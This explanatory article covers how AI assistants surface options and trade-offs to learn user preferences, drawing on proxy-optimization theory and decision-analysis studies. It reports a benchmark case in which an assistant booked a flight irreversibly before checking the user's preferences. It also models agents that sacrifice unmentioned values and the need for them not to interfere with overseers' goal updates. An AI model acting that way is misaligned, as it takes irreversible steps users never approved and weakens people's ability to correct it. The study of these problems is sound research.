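# How AI assistants use options and trade-offs to learn what their users care about

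## What an assistant knows and what its user cares about

An AI assistant is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks a person requests in ordinary words. The request seldom includes everything the person cares about. Suppose a traveler asks for a cheap flight from Boston to Rome in March that doesn't take all day. The assistant compares fares and travel times and buys a $520 ticket with one stop. The price and duration are good, but the stop is at an airport where the traveler hates changing planes, and neither the traveler nor the assistant had mentioned connecting airports.

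In *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems*, a survey of tools that help people search large catalogs, Pu and Chen (2008) observed that people are not aware of all their preferences until they see them violated. Their example is a traveler who thinks about the connecting airport only when an itinerary proposes one they dislike. A traveler using a search tool discovers this while still browsing, but one whose assistant buys the ticket may discover it only after the purchase. One remedy is *surfacing options*, which means showing the user two or more alternatives, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, before acting or recommending.

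Price, duration and connecting airport are *dimensions*, ways in which outcomes differ that a user may care about. An assistant's *blind spot* is the set of dimensions that matter to the user but are missing from the assistant's picture of the user. In the example, the assistant pursued a *proxy objective*, a simplified goal (low fare, short trip) in place of everything the traveler cared about. The request was *underspecified* because several flights would satisfy it as worded, but the traveler would not like them all equally.

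Designers often have good reasons for their proxies. *To the Globe (TTG)* (2024), which describes a travel planner, used price and travel times as proxy criteria, and the travelers it surveyed did rank those two highest. Yet one large group of them cared more about departure times, service and brands. Some users' wishes, such as a hotel room whose door opens to a hallway, might not appear in the available data. The assistant has no reason to protect what the proxy omits, so it may sacrifice much of that to save a few dollars.

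### Who has the missing dimension in view

The traveler may have had a firm preference about that airport all along, perhaps after spending a night on its floor, and forgotten to mention it. In that case, a *clarifying question* is enough. This is a direct question about what the user wants, with no alternatives shown, such as "Are there any airports you'd rather avoid?"

A test run in *PersonaChatBench* (2026) shows what can happen when an assistant skips that question. The traveler was a *simulated user*, a program (usually a language model with hidden preferences) that stands in for a person in training or testing. It wanted the cheapest flight from New York to Los Angeles that met its preferences, which were American Airlines, one layover with balanced legs, and lounge access. Before the traveler had stated any of these, the assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, recorded a $280 Southwest flight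 via Houston. When the traveler objected, the assistant replied that it could not change a recorded choice. One question would have brought out what the assistant needed before it took a step it could not reverse. Picking the cheapest plausible flight was still a defensible reading of the opening request, and it was the best option on three of the 19 tasks.

Some preferences go unsaid because they seem too obvious to mention. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith call these standards "background desiderata." For example, a user might not mention, even when asked to spell out the final goal, that the model shouldn't switch to another programming language halfway through a job. They want the model to infer such things. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* likewise says that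 models should go beyond specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values. Inference is reasonable when nearly everyone wants the same thing, but it won't settle the choice of connecting airport, because travelers differ about airports and nothing in the request indicates which one this traveler prefers.

Now suppose the traveler has only ever flown direct. The assistant's data include the place and length of every connection, but it has never occurred to the traveler that a connection could matter, so they would truthfully answer no to "Any other preferences?" *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel assistants, distinguishes preferences like this from ones the user forgot to mention. A person booking a flight may forget to give the dates, but may realize they want checked luggage only when they see an option that includes it. *ACCORD* calls the second kind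 of preference "triggered". In the shopping tasks, the five models tested scored between 0.09 and 0.30 on satisfying triggered preferences, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 for firm preferences that the simulated shopper already had and would reveal when asked. In the travel tasks, the models did better on triggered preferences but still poorly, and they did about as poorly on preferences that no available option could meet.

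The designers instructed their simulated users to deflect general questions and to reveal a triggered preference only once the assistant mentioned the feature concerned. General questions therefore fail by design, and these figures measure only how rarely the models brought up a relevant feature unprompted.

A specific question is more useful than a general one. "Do you mind where you change planes?" at least draws the traveler's attention to the connecting airport. But a traveler who knows nothing about the airports will struggle to answer, and may need an explanation (the connection is 50 minutes long and means changing terminals) or an actual itinerary to look at. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) sorts product features by whether a shopper needs a question, an example or an explanation to form a view.

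An assistant that knows which dimensions a user cares about may also not know how much each one matters to them. A *trade-off* is a choice in which getting more on one dimension means accepting less on another, and people find it hard to state their trade-offs in the abstract. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a traveler who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would gladly take a lower-rated one at less than half the price. The traveler can't say beforehand how much lower, because that depends on which restaurants there are, but can decide by comparing two real ones. The researchers gave a travel-planning model the same number of replies from a simulated user, whether it asked about preferences or showed concrete plans, and showing plans worked better. They scored how closely the revised request matched the plans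 the user would accept, and showing plans raised that score by 9.7 points out of 100 for this model and 11.2 for a second one.

Sometimes neither the assistant nor the user is aware of a dimension the user would care about. An assistant might rank flights by fare and time, with no data on what the terminal is like, for a traveler who hasn't thought about the terminal either. Neither can then ask about it or explain it to the other. A concrete example that includes more detail than the ranking uses can help.

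*How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar cases from interviews with eight travelers and nine professional travel agents. One mother, reading through a filtered list of child-friendly restaurants, saw a customer's remark that one was the noisiest place the customer had ever been in. She ruled it out at once because the noise would scare her child. She had not asked for quiet, and she discovered the problem only because the review was there to read. Another participant complained that Google's Gemini, by summarizing a destination for him, had "removed everything else I did not know", including a famous zoo that an ordinary web search had turned up. We can't judge how often this happens from eight interviews about the tools of summer 2024, but they do show that a summary can remove the detail that would have alerted a user to something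 they hadn't considered.

An assistant usually can't tell from the request which of these situations it is in. A traveler who forgot to mention the connecting airport types the same sentence as one who never thought of it. This is a reason to show something concrete even where a question might have been enough, since an itinerary that lists the connecting airport will remind the first traveler about it and make the second aware of it.

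With the forgetful traveler, the assistant is doing *preference elicitation*, which means finding out preferences the user already has. But with the other traveler, it is taking part in *preference construction*, in which the user forms a preference during the interaction because of what they see or learn. Tests with simulated users blur this difference because the program's preferences are fixed in advance, even when it reveals them late. The difference matters a good deal for real people, because a preference formed in response to a list may depend on who made the list.

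### Options, questions, permission and recommendations

Before the traveler in Boston buys a ticket, the assistant could show three options: $520 with a tight connection at one airport, $560 with a longer connection at another, or $690 direct. The traveler would see that the airports differ and how much more a direct flight costs, and could react to either. A clarifying question takes less reading and lets the traveler raise something the assistant would never have listed, but it doesn't show these differences and draws only on what the traveler can already say.

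Asking permission comes later, after the assistant has chosen an action, as in "Shall I book the $520 flight?" A yes means that the flight is acceptable as described, not that the traveler prefers it to flights they weren't shown. If the traveler says no, the assistant has to guess why. Permission requests do guard against unwanted purchases and deleted files, which is their main purpose.

Anthropic's documentation for developers who build applications on Claude distinguishes two kinds of pause. In one, Claude asks the user to approve an action, such as running a command. In the other, it asks a multiple-choice question, with two to four options, when a task has several valid approaches. The documentation advises developers to add a free-text "Other" option, because the preset options won't always cover what users want. Labels alone also don't show users the trade-offs. Someone choosing between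 two databases by name, for example, doesn't learn what each would make harder later.

An assistant can also show an editable list of decisions the user may want to weigh in on, such as how to handle missing values. PISTA, a spreadsheet assistant described in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), does this because its designers found that when people gave vague instructions, the software made implicit decisions that users noticed only after it had carried them out. The list tells people that a choice exists, even before anyone lays out the alternatives.

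A single recommendation with reasons is the shortest of these formats, and often what people want. Its weakness is that the reasons tend to cover only the factors the assistant used to choose. "I suggest the $520 flight because it is the cheapest and takes under twelve hours" is true, but it wouldn't prompt the user to think about airports. This weakness is most serious in a *value-laden choice*, where the right answer depends on the user's priorities as well as the facts. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) gives the example of choosing between term and whole life insurance, and argues that an assistant should lay out the trade-off instead of deciding for the user.

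### Where the practice comes from and what it costs

The idea is much older than language models. In the 1970s, decision analysts including Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa learned people's trade-offs by having them compare specific alternatives. Builders of interactive recommender systems later let users criticize example products instead. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) describes the resulting preferences as "volunteered and constructed, not directly asked". Research on human-computer interaction added the rule that software unsure of its user's goals should clarify those goals or do less. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this rule with an autocomplete feature that offers three or four suggestions instead of completing the text itself.

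All of these methods take up the user's time and attention, so an assistant should offer options only when they justify it. Spending a minute on three itineraries is worthwhile if it could prevent a bad day of travel, but spending that minute on a reorder of printer paper is a nuisance, and people who meet many such nuisances will stop reading. Askell and Carlsmith consider it a fault when an assistant checks in or asks more than a simple task needs. An older approach, which Amershi and colleagues trace to work by Eric Horvitz, is for software to weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks of acting on its best guess against those of waiting for the user. But an assistant that has overlooked a dimension can't put a number on the benefit of learning about it.

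How many options to show is a separate problem. Pu and Chen report an analysis of how many items a search tool must display to be sure of including the user's favorite when its model of the user is somewhat wrong. With up to five stated preferences, the number is typically between 5 and 20, and it grows as the user states more. An early travel tool showed as many as 30 itineraries. That many can work on a screen built for browsing, but not in a chat window. Yet an assistant that cuts the list to three must choose which differences the user sees, based on the same incomplete model of the user that it is trying to improve.

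Offering options can also influence what the user comes to want, which is the drawback that is hardest to measure. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports a study in which people described the feed they would like to have, and participants often adopted, edited or reacted against the options the system proposed. The paper concludes that suggestions help shape preferences as well as express them. It also credits well-chosen suggestions with raising aspects that users had not considered, so the same suggestions can both help users and influence them.

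The influence need not be deliberate. Pu and Chen describe a shopper who wants a camera with good resolution, and a tool that suggests one with four times the usual resolution, weight and price. The example covers resolution but misrepresents its trade-offs, so the shopper may conclude that good resolution always makes a camera that heavy and expensive, and stop asking for it.

Researchers and companies have tried to deal with blind spots using approaches that range from a mathematical model and experiments with people to assistants already in use. These attempts can be compared by which dimensions they revealed, what revealed them (a question, an example, a comparison or an explanation), and how much time, confusion or steering the user put up with.

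## A mathematical model of an assistant given an incomplete goal

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modeled an assistant that pursues an incomplete goal as far as it can, and proved how this affects everything the goal leaves out. They also proved that a person who keeps revising the goal can do better. Revising the goal is related to surfacing options but isn't the same thing.

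### The person, the agent and the limit on resources

In the model, an agent changes the world for a person who wants it to be a certain way. A list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), describes the state of the world. Each number is the level of one *attribute*, or dimension, and is scaled so that more is always better (cheapness instead of price, quiet instead of noise). A utility function U(s) measures how good a state is for the person. It rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.

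A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost function that also rises with every attribute, so the agent can't raise every attribute at once. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ.

The person can't give the agent U, because listing everything they care about would take too much work. Instead they pick J of the L attributes, with J smaller than L, and give the agent a proxy objective Ũ that depends only on those. The other attributes are called *unmentioned*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent raises Ũ as high as the limits allow, and they assume almost nothing about how it does so.

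### Why the unmentioned attributes fall to their floors

Their Theorem 1 shows that if an agent settles in some final state s*, every unmentioned attribute k is at its floor there, so s*ₖ = bₖ.

To prove this, suppose the agent has settled on a state that maximizes the proxy Ũ while an unmentioned attribute k is still above its floor. Lowering k by a small amount ε reduces the cost without changing Ũ, which doesn't depend on k. The agent can then raise one of the mentioned attributes by a small amount δ, and the state is still feasible. This increases Ũ, so the original state wasn't the maximum.

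This happens even if the assistant's goal doesn't penalize the unmentioned attributes, because the assistant would accept a much worse connecting airport to save the traveler a cent. But the proof requires every attribute to cost something. If the pleasant airport were also the cheapest, the assistant would choose it by luck. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, wrote that the results depend heavily on these "strict increase" assumptions, and that a cursory reader could think the theorems establish more than they do. Flights also come in a limited number of combinations, so an assistant can't always trade a little comfort for a few cents.

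Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Because of the squaring, raising an attribute by 1 uses more of the 100 units the higher the attribute already is. Going from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, and going from 7 to 8 uses 15. We set every floor to 0, because below zero an attribute's square shrinks as the attribute rises.

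Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is very hard to measure, so suppose the designers tell the agent to maximize the sum of ad revenue (a) and engagement quality (b). By Theorem 1, diversity and well-being go to 0. The agent can then use the whole budget for a and b, with a² + b² ≤ 100. Their sum is largest when each is √50, or about 7.1, for a total of about 14.1. In general, if the goal gives equal weight to J attributes, each ends at 10/√J and their total is 10√J.

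| Attributes in the goal | Final level of each | Final utility | Change from (4, 4, 4, 4), worth 16 | Change from (2, 2, 2, 2), worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | −6 | +2 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 14.1 | −1.9 | +6.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 17.3 | +1.3 | +9.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | +4 | +12 |

The same two-attribute goal makes things worse from the first starting point and better from the second, so an incomplete goal can still be a net benefit to someone who starts out badly off. They would gain more from a fuller goal. Adding a third attribute increases the gain by 3.2, and adding the fourth increases it by another 2.7.

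### When an incomplete goal leaves the person worse off

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a condition under which harm is certain: for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and are worth at least u is *compact*. Such a set includes its edges and doesn't extend to infinity. So if the agent moves the state far enough in any direction, the state either exceeds the cost limit or is worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove (Theorem 2) that this condition holds if and only if, for any incomplete goal and any level u, however low, the agent drives utility to u or below whenever the floor under an unmentioned attribute is low enough.

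The philosopher Sven Neth gives a smaller example of this in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Each state has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. A state is worth x + y, and it is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The agent maximizes happiness alone. If beauty cannot go below 0, the agent ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If the limit is −10 instead, the agent lowers beauty to −10, which raises happiness only to 4.32 and reduces the total from 4.25 to about −5.7.

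Compactness fails in another of Neth's examples, where the limit is x + y ≤ 5, a state's utility is x + 2y, and the agent maximizes y. The agent can always give up a unit of x to gain a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the exchange raises utility wherever the floor is set. Compactness is more likely when returns diminish, meaning that each further unit of an attribute adds less utility or requires giving up more of the other attributes.

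Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. The first is that it's too weak to guarantee harm. If the happiness and beauty example starts at (2, 2), worth 4, the agent ends at a state worth 4.25, so the person gains even though compactness holds throughout. The agent reaches the floor before it does any damage, as it did from (2, 2, 2, 2) above. Theorem 2 is about what would happen if floors were low, but they may not be; for example, the worst connecting airport on sale might be only a bit dull.

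The other reason is that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Suppose that nothing can be worse than −100. Then every feasible state is worth at least −100, and because the condition ignores the floors, these states extend downward forever, so the condition fails. Neth gives an example that replaces x + y with an S-shaped function of the same sum, which stays between 0 and 1 and ranks all the states in the same order. Compactness now fails, even though the agent ends up in the same corner and the person still likes that corner less than a balanced state.

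Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state that is best for the person, some unmentioned attribute is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance*: in the starting state, some unmentioned attribute is above its floor, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start.

Under Minimal Balance, the agent's final state can't be the best one, because by Theorem 1 every attribute the goal leaves out ends up at its minimum. The best state in the recommender example is (5, 5, 5, 5), so Minimal Balance holds there for every incomplete goal. The final state could still be better than the current one, though. Under Actual Balance, the agent is guaranteed to eventually make things worse than if it had done nothing. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department may gain from letting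 the significance of each paper slip a little, but if significance falls to its minimum, no number of papers can make up for it.

Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. A recommender that starts with all four attributes at 4.5, a state worth 18, meets the condition because no state with an attribute at zero is worth more than 17.3. A recommender that starts at (4, 4, 4, 4), a state worth 16, doesn't meet it, because a state with only well-being at zero could be worth 17.3. Optimizing the two-attribute goal from there still does harm, because it takes two attributes to zero at once.

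Neth also suggests measuring the loss from an incomplete goal as *ideal proxy loss*, which is the value of the best feasible state minus the value of the state the agent ends in. For the two-attribute goal it is 20 − 14.1 = 5.9, which is the most that a complete goal would be worth to the person in time, money or effort. This figure would help an assistant decide whether to interrupt its user, but calculating it requires the utility function that the person couldn't write down.

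### Whether a fuller goal at the start would be enough

An agent's goal can include every attribute and still lead to a bad state if the agent trades one attribute for another at different rates than the person would. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied such agents in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They proved that if any state on the frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling, is bad for the person, then some goal that includes every attribute leads to a state at least that bad. In their example, an agent buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. Its goal includes both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, but with the wrong exchange rate it gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

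The recommender has the same problem when its goal covers all four attributes but gives ad revenue ten times the weight of each of the others. The agent ends near (9.9, 1, 1, 1), worth 12.8, which is less than the 14.1 it reached when its goal covered only two attributes, weighted equally. Cross and colleagues prove only that such goals exist and don't estimate how likely they are. Still, an assistant that learns that a traveler cares about connecting airports, without learning how much, could serve the traveler badly.

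A person may also have to spell out an impractical amount in advance. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information about a designer's wishes a fixed goal must contain before a very capable agent can safely pursue it. They score outcomes from −1 to 1, so Neth's complaint about unlimited utility doesn't apply. In their model, specifying a single safe outcome isn't enough, because it may turn out to be unattainable, and the goal must then rank many alternatives correctly. They suggest that the goal for an agent that maintains a company's software could require millions or billions of terabytes of information.

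The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. People's preferences are more regular. For example, a parent who rules out one noisy restaurant will probably rule out the next. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement would stay very large, but their argument is about highly capable agents in complex settings, and a flight search is much simpler. They recommend exploring agents that update their goals as they work, using the designer's feedback and asking about outcomes they are unsure of. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

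### Revising the goal along the way

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive version of the model, the person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals. Each time, they can leave the goal as it is, replace it with another that covers no more attributes than before, or switch the agent off.

Without further assumptions, this doesn't help. An agent could increase its proxy objective by raising a mentioned attribute slightly while destroying a huge amount of an unmentioned one, and it could do so before the person next checks. A person who wants the best worst-case guarantee should therefore switch the agent off immediately and gain nothing (Proposition 3).

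To get a better result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent is *efficient*. It may still cut an unmentioned attribute, but only as far as it must to make room for a mentioned one. The person then needs to know which attributes to mention, and for this the paper defines the *sensitivity* of attribute i:

sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The numerator is how much utility rises when the attribute increases slightly, and the denominator is how much of the budget that increase uses. Sensitivity is therefore the utility gained per unit of resources, or roughly how much the person cares about the attribute in the current state. For the traveler, it would be how much a better connection improves the trip for each dollar it adds to the fare.

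In the recommender example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s), so it falls as the attribute rises. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little ad revenue or engagement quality but plenty of diversity and well-being. That state uses the entire budget and has a utility of 16. The first two attributes have a sensitivity of 1/2 and the other two have 1/14, so the person should start by mentioning ad revenue and engagement quality. If the agent treats the attributes within each pair equally, raising the first two from 1 to 2 lowers the others by only about 0.2 each, and utility rises to 17.6.

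Theorem 3 generalizes this step. If the goal tracks the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, then near the current state any efficient change that raises the proxy also raises the person's utility. The guarantee is only local, because sensitivities change as the agent works. In the example they become equal at (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility reaches 20. An agent that keeps the same goal continues past that point. Raising the first two attributes from 6 to 7 lowers the other two by about 2.7 each. At (7, 7, 1, 1) utility is back to 16, and it ends at 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, which also began with high diversity and well-being, utility likewise rose, leveled off and then fell quickly.

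The person therefore has to look often enough to change or stop the agent in time. In Proposition 4, the agent moves at a speed below ε and the person looks at intervals of δ, so the agent travels less than εδ between looks. Everything within that distance must lie inside the region where Theorem 3 applies, so the person must check a faster agent more often. A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, found it interesting that the frequency matters even when every change is reversible, and noted that the agent must not interfere with the updates.

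The guarantee of improvement ends when the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal, which can happen before the process reaches the best state. With two attributes allowed in the goal, it ends at (4, 4, 4, 7.2), worth 19.2, because the agent might raise two of the low attributes by lowering the third. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell avoid this by also requiring the agent to hold all unmentioned attributes constant. If the person then always mentions the most and least sensitive attributes, the process converges to the best state (Proposition 5).

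Holding the unmentioned attributes constant helps a lot even without any revisions. From (4, 4, 4, 4), the two-attribute goal would then lead to (5.8, 5.8, 4, 4), which is worth 19.7 instead of 14.1. But the agent would have to preserve things that nobody has told it about. A NeurIPS reviewer also pointed out that the world changes by itself. If the height of a growing tree is an unmentioned attribute, the agent would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

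Neth doubts that changing the goal can work as a general solution, because it assumes away the reasons for using a proxy. Any attribute might become one of the most sensitive, so someone must be able to measure all of them, and people usually use proxies because they can't. Measuring sensitivities also requires measuring true utility. The convergence result requires compactness and unmentioned attributes that stay constant. Neth does accept that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent harm.

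Neth proposes an alternative, "chill optimization", which requires much less of the person. They give the agent the best goal they can think of, stop it when things seem to be getting worse, and try to write a better goal. They only need to know whether utility is going up or down. Even that can be difficult, since the agent's effects may be delayed and changes may have some other cause. The method also gives no protection against a single bad step. If a traveler realizes that things have gotten worse only after the assistant has bought a nonrefundable ticket, it is too late to stop the purchase.

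### From revising the goal to showing options

These results partly support the view that assistants should show users options, but they do not prove it. They show that pursuing a fixed, incomplete goal can do harm that revising the goal would avoid, and that large steps between checks are dangerous. Buying a ticket is a large step because the traveler can't check it partway through. If the assistant shows three itineraries first, the traveler can check them while it is still possible to change the outcome.

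The paper proves that the exchange is sufficient under the model's assumptions but not that it is necessary, as one of the NeurIPS reviewers observed. The same reviewer raised the more serious problem that the person in the model has to know which attributes are most sensitive, and calculating that takes the full utility function. A person who had that function could simply give it to the agent. In reality, the reviewer wrote, much of the difficulty is that people aren't aware of all the attributes that matter most to them, and the evidence on how people list their own objectives supports this.

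The model covers the traveler who knows all their preferences but can't state them all at once, not the one who has never thought about connecting airports. In the model, the person sees the complete state of the world and recognizes its value, whereas a real user sees a short description of each flight, and someone else has chosen what it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list uncertain preferences and the limits of human rationality as topics for future work.

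Offering options might supply some of the missing knowledge. Suppose the traveler sees a $520 flight with a tight connection, a $560 flight with a longer connection and a $690 direct flight, and picks the second. If the flights are otherwise alike, the longer connection is worth at least $40 to them, and flying direct isn't worth another $130. The choice gives the assistant rough information about the traveler's sensitivities without the traveler having to state an exchange rate.

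Researchers in optimization have worked this way since the 1970s. *ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a chat interface for problems with several competing objectives, describes two early methods. One, by Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg, asks the person for local trade-offs and uses the answers to move toward better solutions. The other, by Zionts and Wallenius, asks which of two alternatives the person prefers and works out weights that fit the answers. These methods replace the model's all-knowing person with one who answers questions, but *ParetoChat* notes that they still assume the answers are stable.

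In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested how well choices convey trade-offs to an AI model. They had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices, and another received the instructions. When people then chose from 13 new pairs, the copy with the choices predicted 74% of their decisions, and the copy with the instructions predicted 71%. With only two choices, the model predicted about as accurately as it did with the written instructions, even though people could look back at all 13 of their choices while writing.

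The difference is small. Choices worked better for about half of the people, instructions for a quarter, and the two worked equally well for the rest. When people had to pick which copy would act for them, they chose the more accurate one no more often than chance. Instructions that an AI wrote did about as well as the choices, so the relevant information can be put into words, but people find it hard to do.

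These results support using options to learn how much each known dimension matters, but they don't cover missing dimensions. Each lottery came with its possible payments, their odds, and five summary figures such as the average payment, and a lottery has no other features that a person could have overlooked.

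## What people leave out when they say what they want

If users wrote fuller requests, an assistant might not need to show them options. The traveler in Boston could spend five minutes listing everything that matters to them in a flight, then send the list. Whether this would work depends on how many of the things they care about people can think of without help. Decision analysts measured this well before AI assistants existed.

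### How much people omit

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) had business students write down every objective that mattered to them in a decision of their own. An objective is something the person wants from the decision, such as good pay or a location near family. The students then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, checked the ones relevant to them, and matched those to what they had written. The unmatched items were objectives they considered relevant but had left out.

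In one of the three studies, 28 students were choosing a summer internship at the time. They had a week to think, a reminder partway through, and encouragement to consult other people. They later checked an average of 14.8 objectives but had left 7.9 of those (53%) off their own lists. The other two studies were about choosing a business school, which the students had already done. The 62 full-time students in one omitted 56% of their relevant objectives, and the 70 executive students in the other omitted 54%.

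Many of the omitted objectives were important. The internship students later rated each objective from 1 to 9, and gave the omitted ones an average of 6.8, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed. The executive students ranked their top ten a week after making their lists, and 35% had omitted the objective they ranked first, while 79% had omitted at least one of their top five. The omissions don't seem to be due to lack of effort, because students who wrote short lists didn't go on to recognize more omissions than the others.

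A long list can also prompt people to endorse things they don't care about. To check for careless answers, Bond and colleagues had the internship students also rate an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees. Its average rating was only 2.9, so students didn't rate an item highly just because it was listed. But this was a single item, and it tested the ratings, not the earlier step of checking boxes.

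People clearly omit a lot that matters to them, but the figure of about half also depends on how finely the researchers divided the list. The internship list has separate entries for enhancing one's resume and for becoming more attractive to employers, which a student might regard as one aim. The researchers allowed for this by letting students match one written objective to several entries, and students matched generously. For example, one student matched a multicultural group of coworkers to "opportunities to interact with senior managers".

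Executives had similar trouble listing their company's objectives. In the 1990s, the disk drive maker Seagate was combining about a dozen acquired firms into one software company. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked about groups they might have overlooked, such as customers and shareholders, and sent each a written list to amend. The combined list had 39 objectives, and the executives agreed that it represented what the company wanted to achieve. On average, each had named only 14. Bond and colleagues didn't test whether a fuller list leads to better decisions, in this case or in the student studies.

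### Which prompts help

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) looked at why people leave objectives out. They had students list what they wanted in a poster for their room, showed them 36 possible objectives, and asked why they had missed some. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% said their thinking had been too narrow. One wrote that they "got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things". Another 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough.

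The lists from the 2008 studies were narrow too. The researchers sorted one master list into four categories and found that students had written 2.6 objectives in their fullest category and 0.6 in their emptiest. If omissions had been spread evenly, those figures would have been 1.8 and 1.4. Research on memory offers an explanation. Recalling one item brings related items to mind, but moving to a different category takes effort. A student thinking about pay may go on to think of bonuses, but not of whether the work would be enjoyable.

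This helps explain why people recognize an objective more easily than they recall it. A traveler thinking about fares has to change subjects, unprompted, to recall the connecting airport. When an itinerary lists the airport, the traveler only has to judge whether it matters.

Bond and colleagues also tested whether a better request could make up for the missing prompt. They asked 295 business students to list their objectives for an internship, and the students listed an average of 6.4 each. The researchers then asked for more, using one of six requests.

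| Request | Average number of objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 |
| Most people list less than half; add any more you can | 2.77 |
| Same warning; add at least three | 3.08 |
| Same warning; add at least six | 3.90 |
| Same warning; add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Same warning; add any more, using these four categories | 3.56 |

The plain request is close to an assistant's "Anything else?", and 80% of the students who received it added nothing. Students who received the warning also read that the objectives people omit are as important as the ones they list, and that most people can find more with a little thought. The warning raised the number of objectives students added fivefold, and asking for a specific number raised it further. Students rated the added objectives about as important as their original ones. An assistant could easily use this wording,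 but few travelers would want to write nine more objectives for a flight.

Seeing sample objectives didn't help students in another experiment. One group saw four samples, three of them about reputation or rankings, before listing their objectives for choosing a business school. After the researchers adjusted for the samples, this group had listed no more objectives than a group that saw none, and its members later recognized more objectives on the master list that they had left out (10.8 compared with 7.9). Psychologists have found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. An assistant that shows three flights differing only in price and duration might likewise keep the traveler's attention on those two attributes.

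People leave out many of their objectives even on a second attempt with help. The researchers asked 20 doctoral students to list their objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then gave them five categories to consider and asked them to try again. The students wrote down 9.6 objectives on the first attempt and another 2.9 on the second. When they were shown a master list, they checked about 22 objectives as relevant, including nine or so that they had not written down on either attempt.

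### Language models as a source of missing objectives

Most personal decisions don't come with a master list of objectives, but a language model can write one in seconds. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, tested how good such lists are. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to list objectives for six organizational and policy decisions for which experienced analysts had already published their own. They rated the results from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and people who had written the original papers reviewed the ratings.

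The objectives were easy to understand, with a median rating of 6.25, but the median for completeness was only 2.75. The lists were also long and repetitive. For decisions about evacuating large buildings, the model produced 20 objectives but left out the risks to responders and the effect on friends and relatives. Explaining in the prompt what makes a good set of objectives barely helped. Keeney reviewed the two evacuation lists and called both "better than most individuals could create", but said neither should be used for a quality decision analysis.

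For two of the decisions, Simon and Siebert also gave the model techniques for thinking of objectives, then an expert critique of its first attempt. The lists became shorter and much less repetitive. Completeness rose from 3 to 4 for one decision but fell from 5 to 4.5 for the other.

Simon and Siebert report similar weaknesses in other models available in early 2025. Today's models are far more capable and might omit less. But the test used organizations, because individuals' preferences vary too much for anyone to write a credible reference list. It therefore can't show how well a model would cover one traveler's concerns. Simon and Siebert advise people to list their own objectives before looking at the model's, so that its suggestions don't anchor their thinking. This advice fits the poor results for sample objectives.

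A model's suggestions also tend to be general. In *CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a procurement executive said that ChatGPT's reports on product reviews covered things like reasonable price and good quality but missed the details that mattered. The paper's tool has a language model propose criteria for a purchase, then shows the user which parts of the customer reviews those criteria don't cover. In the case studies, the first set of criteria covered less than 60% of the review excerpts. Much of the rest may be unimportant, but a buyer who reads that a driver stopped working after a macOS update may realize that compatibility is essential.

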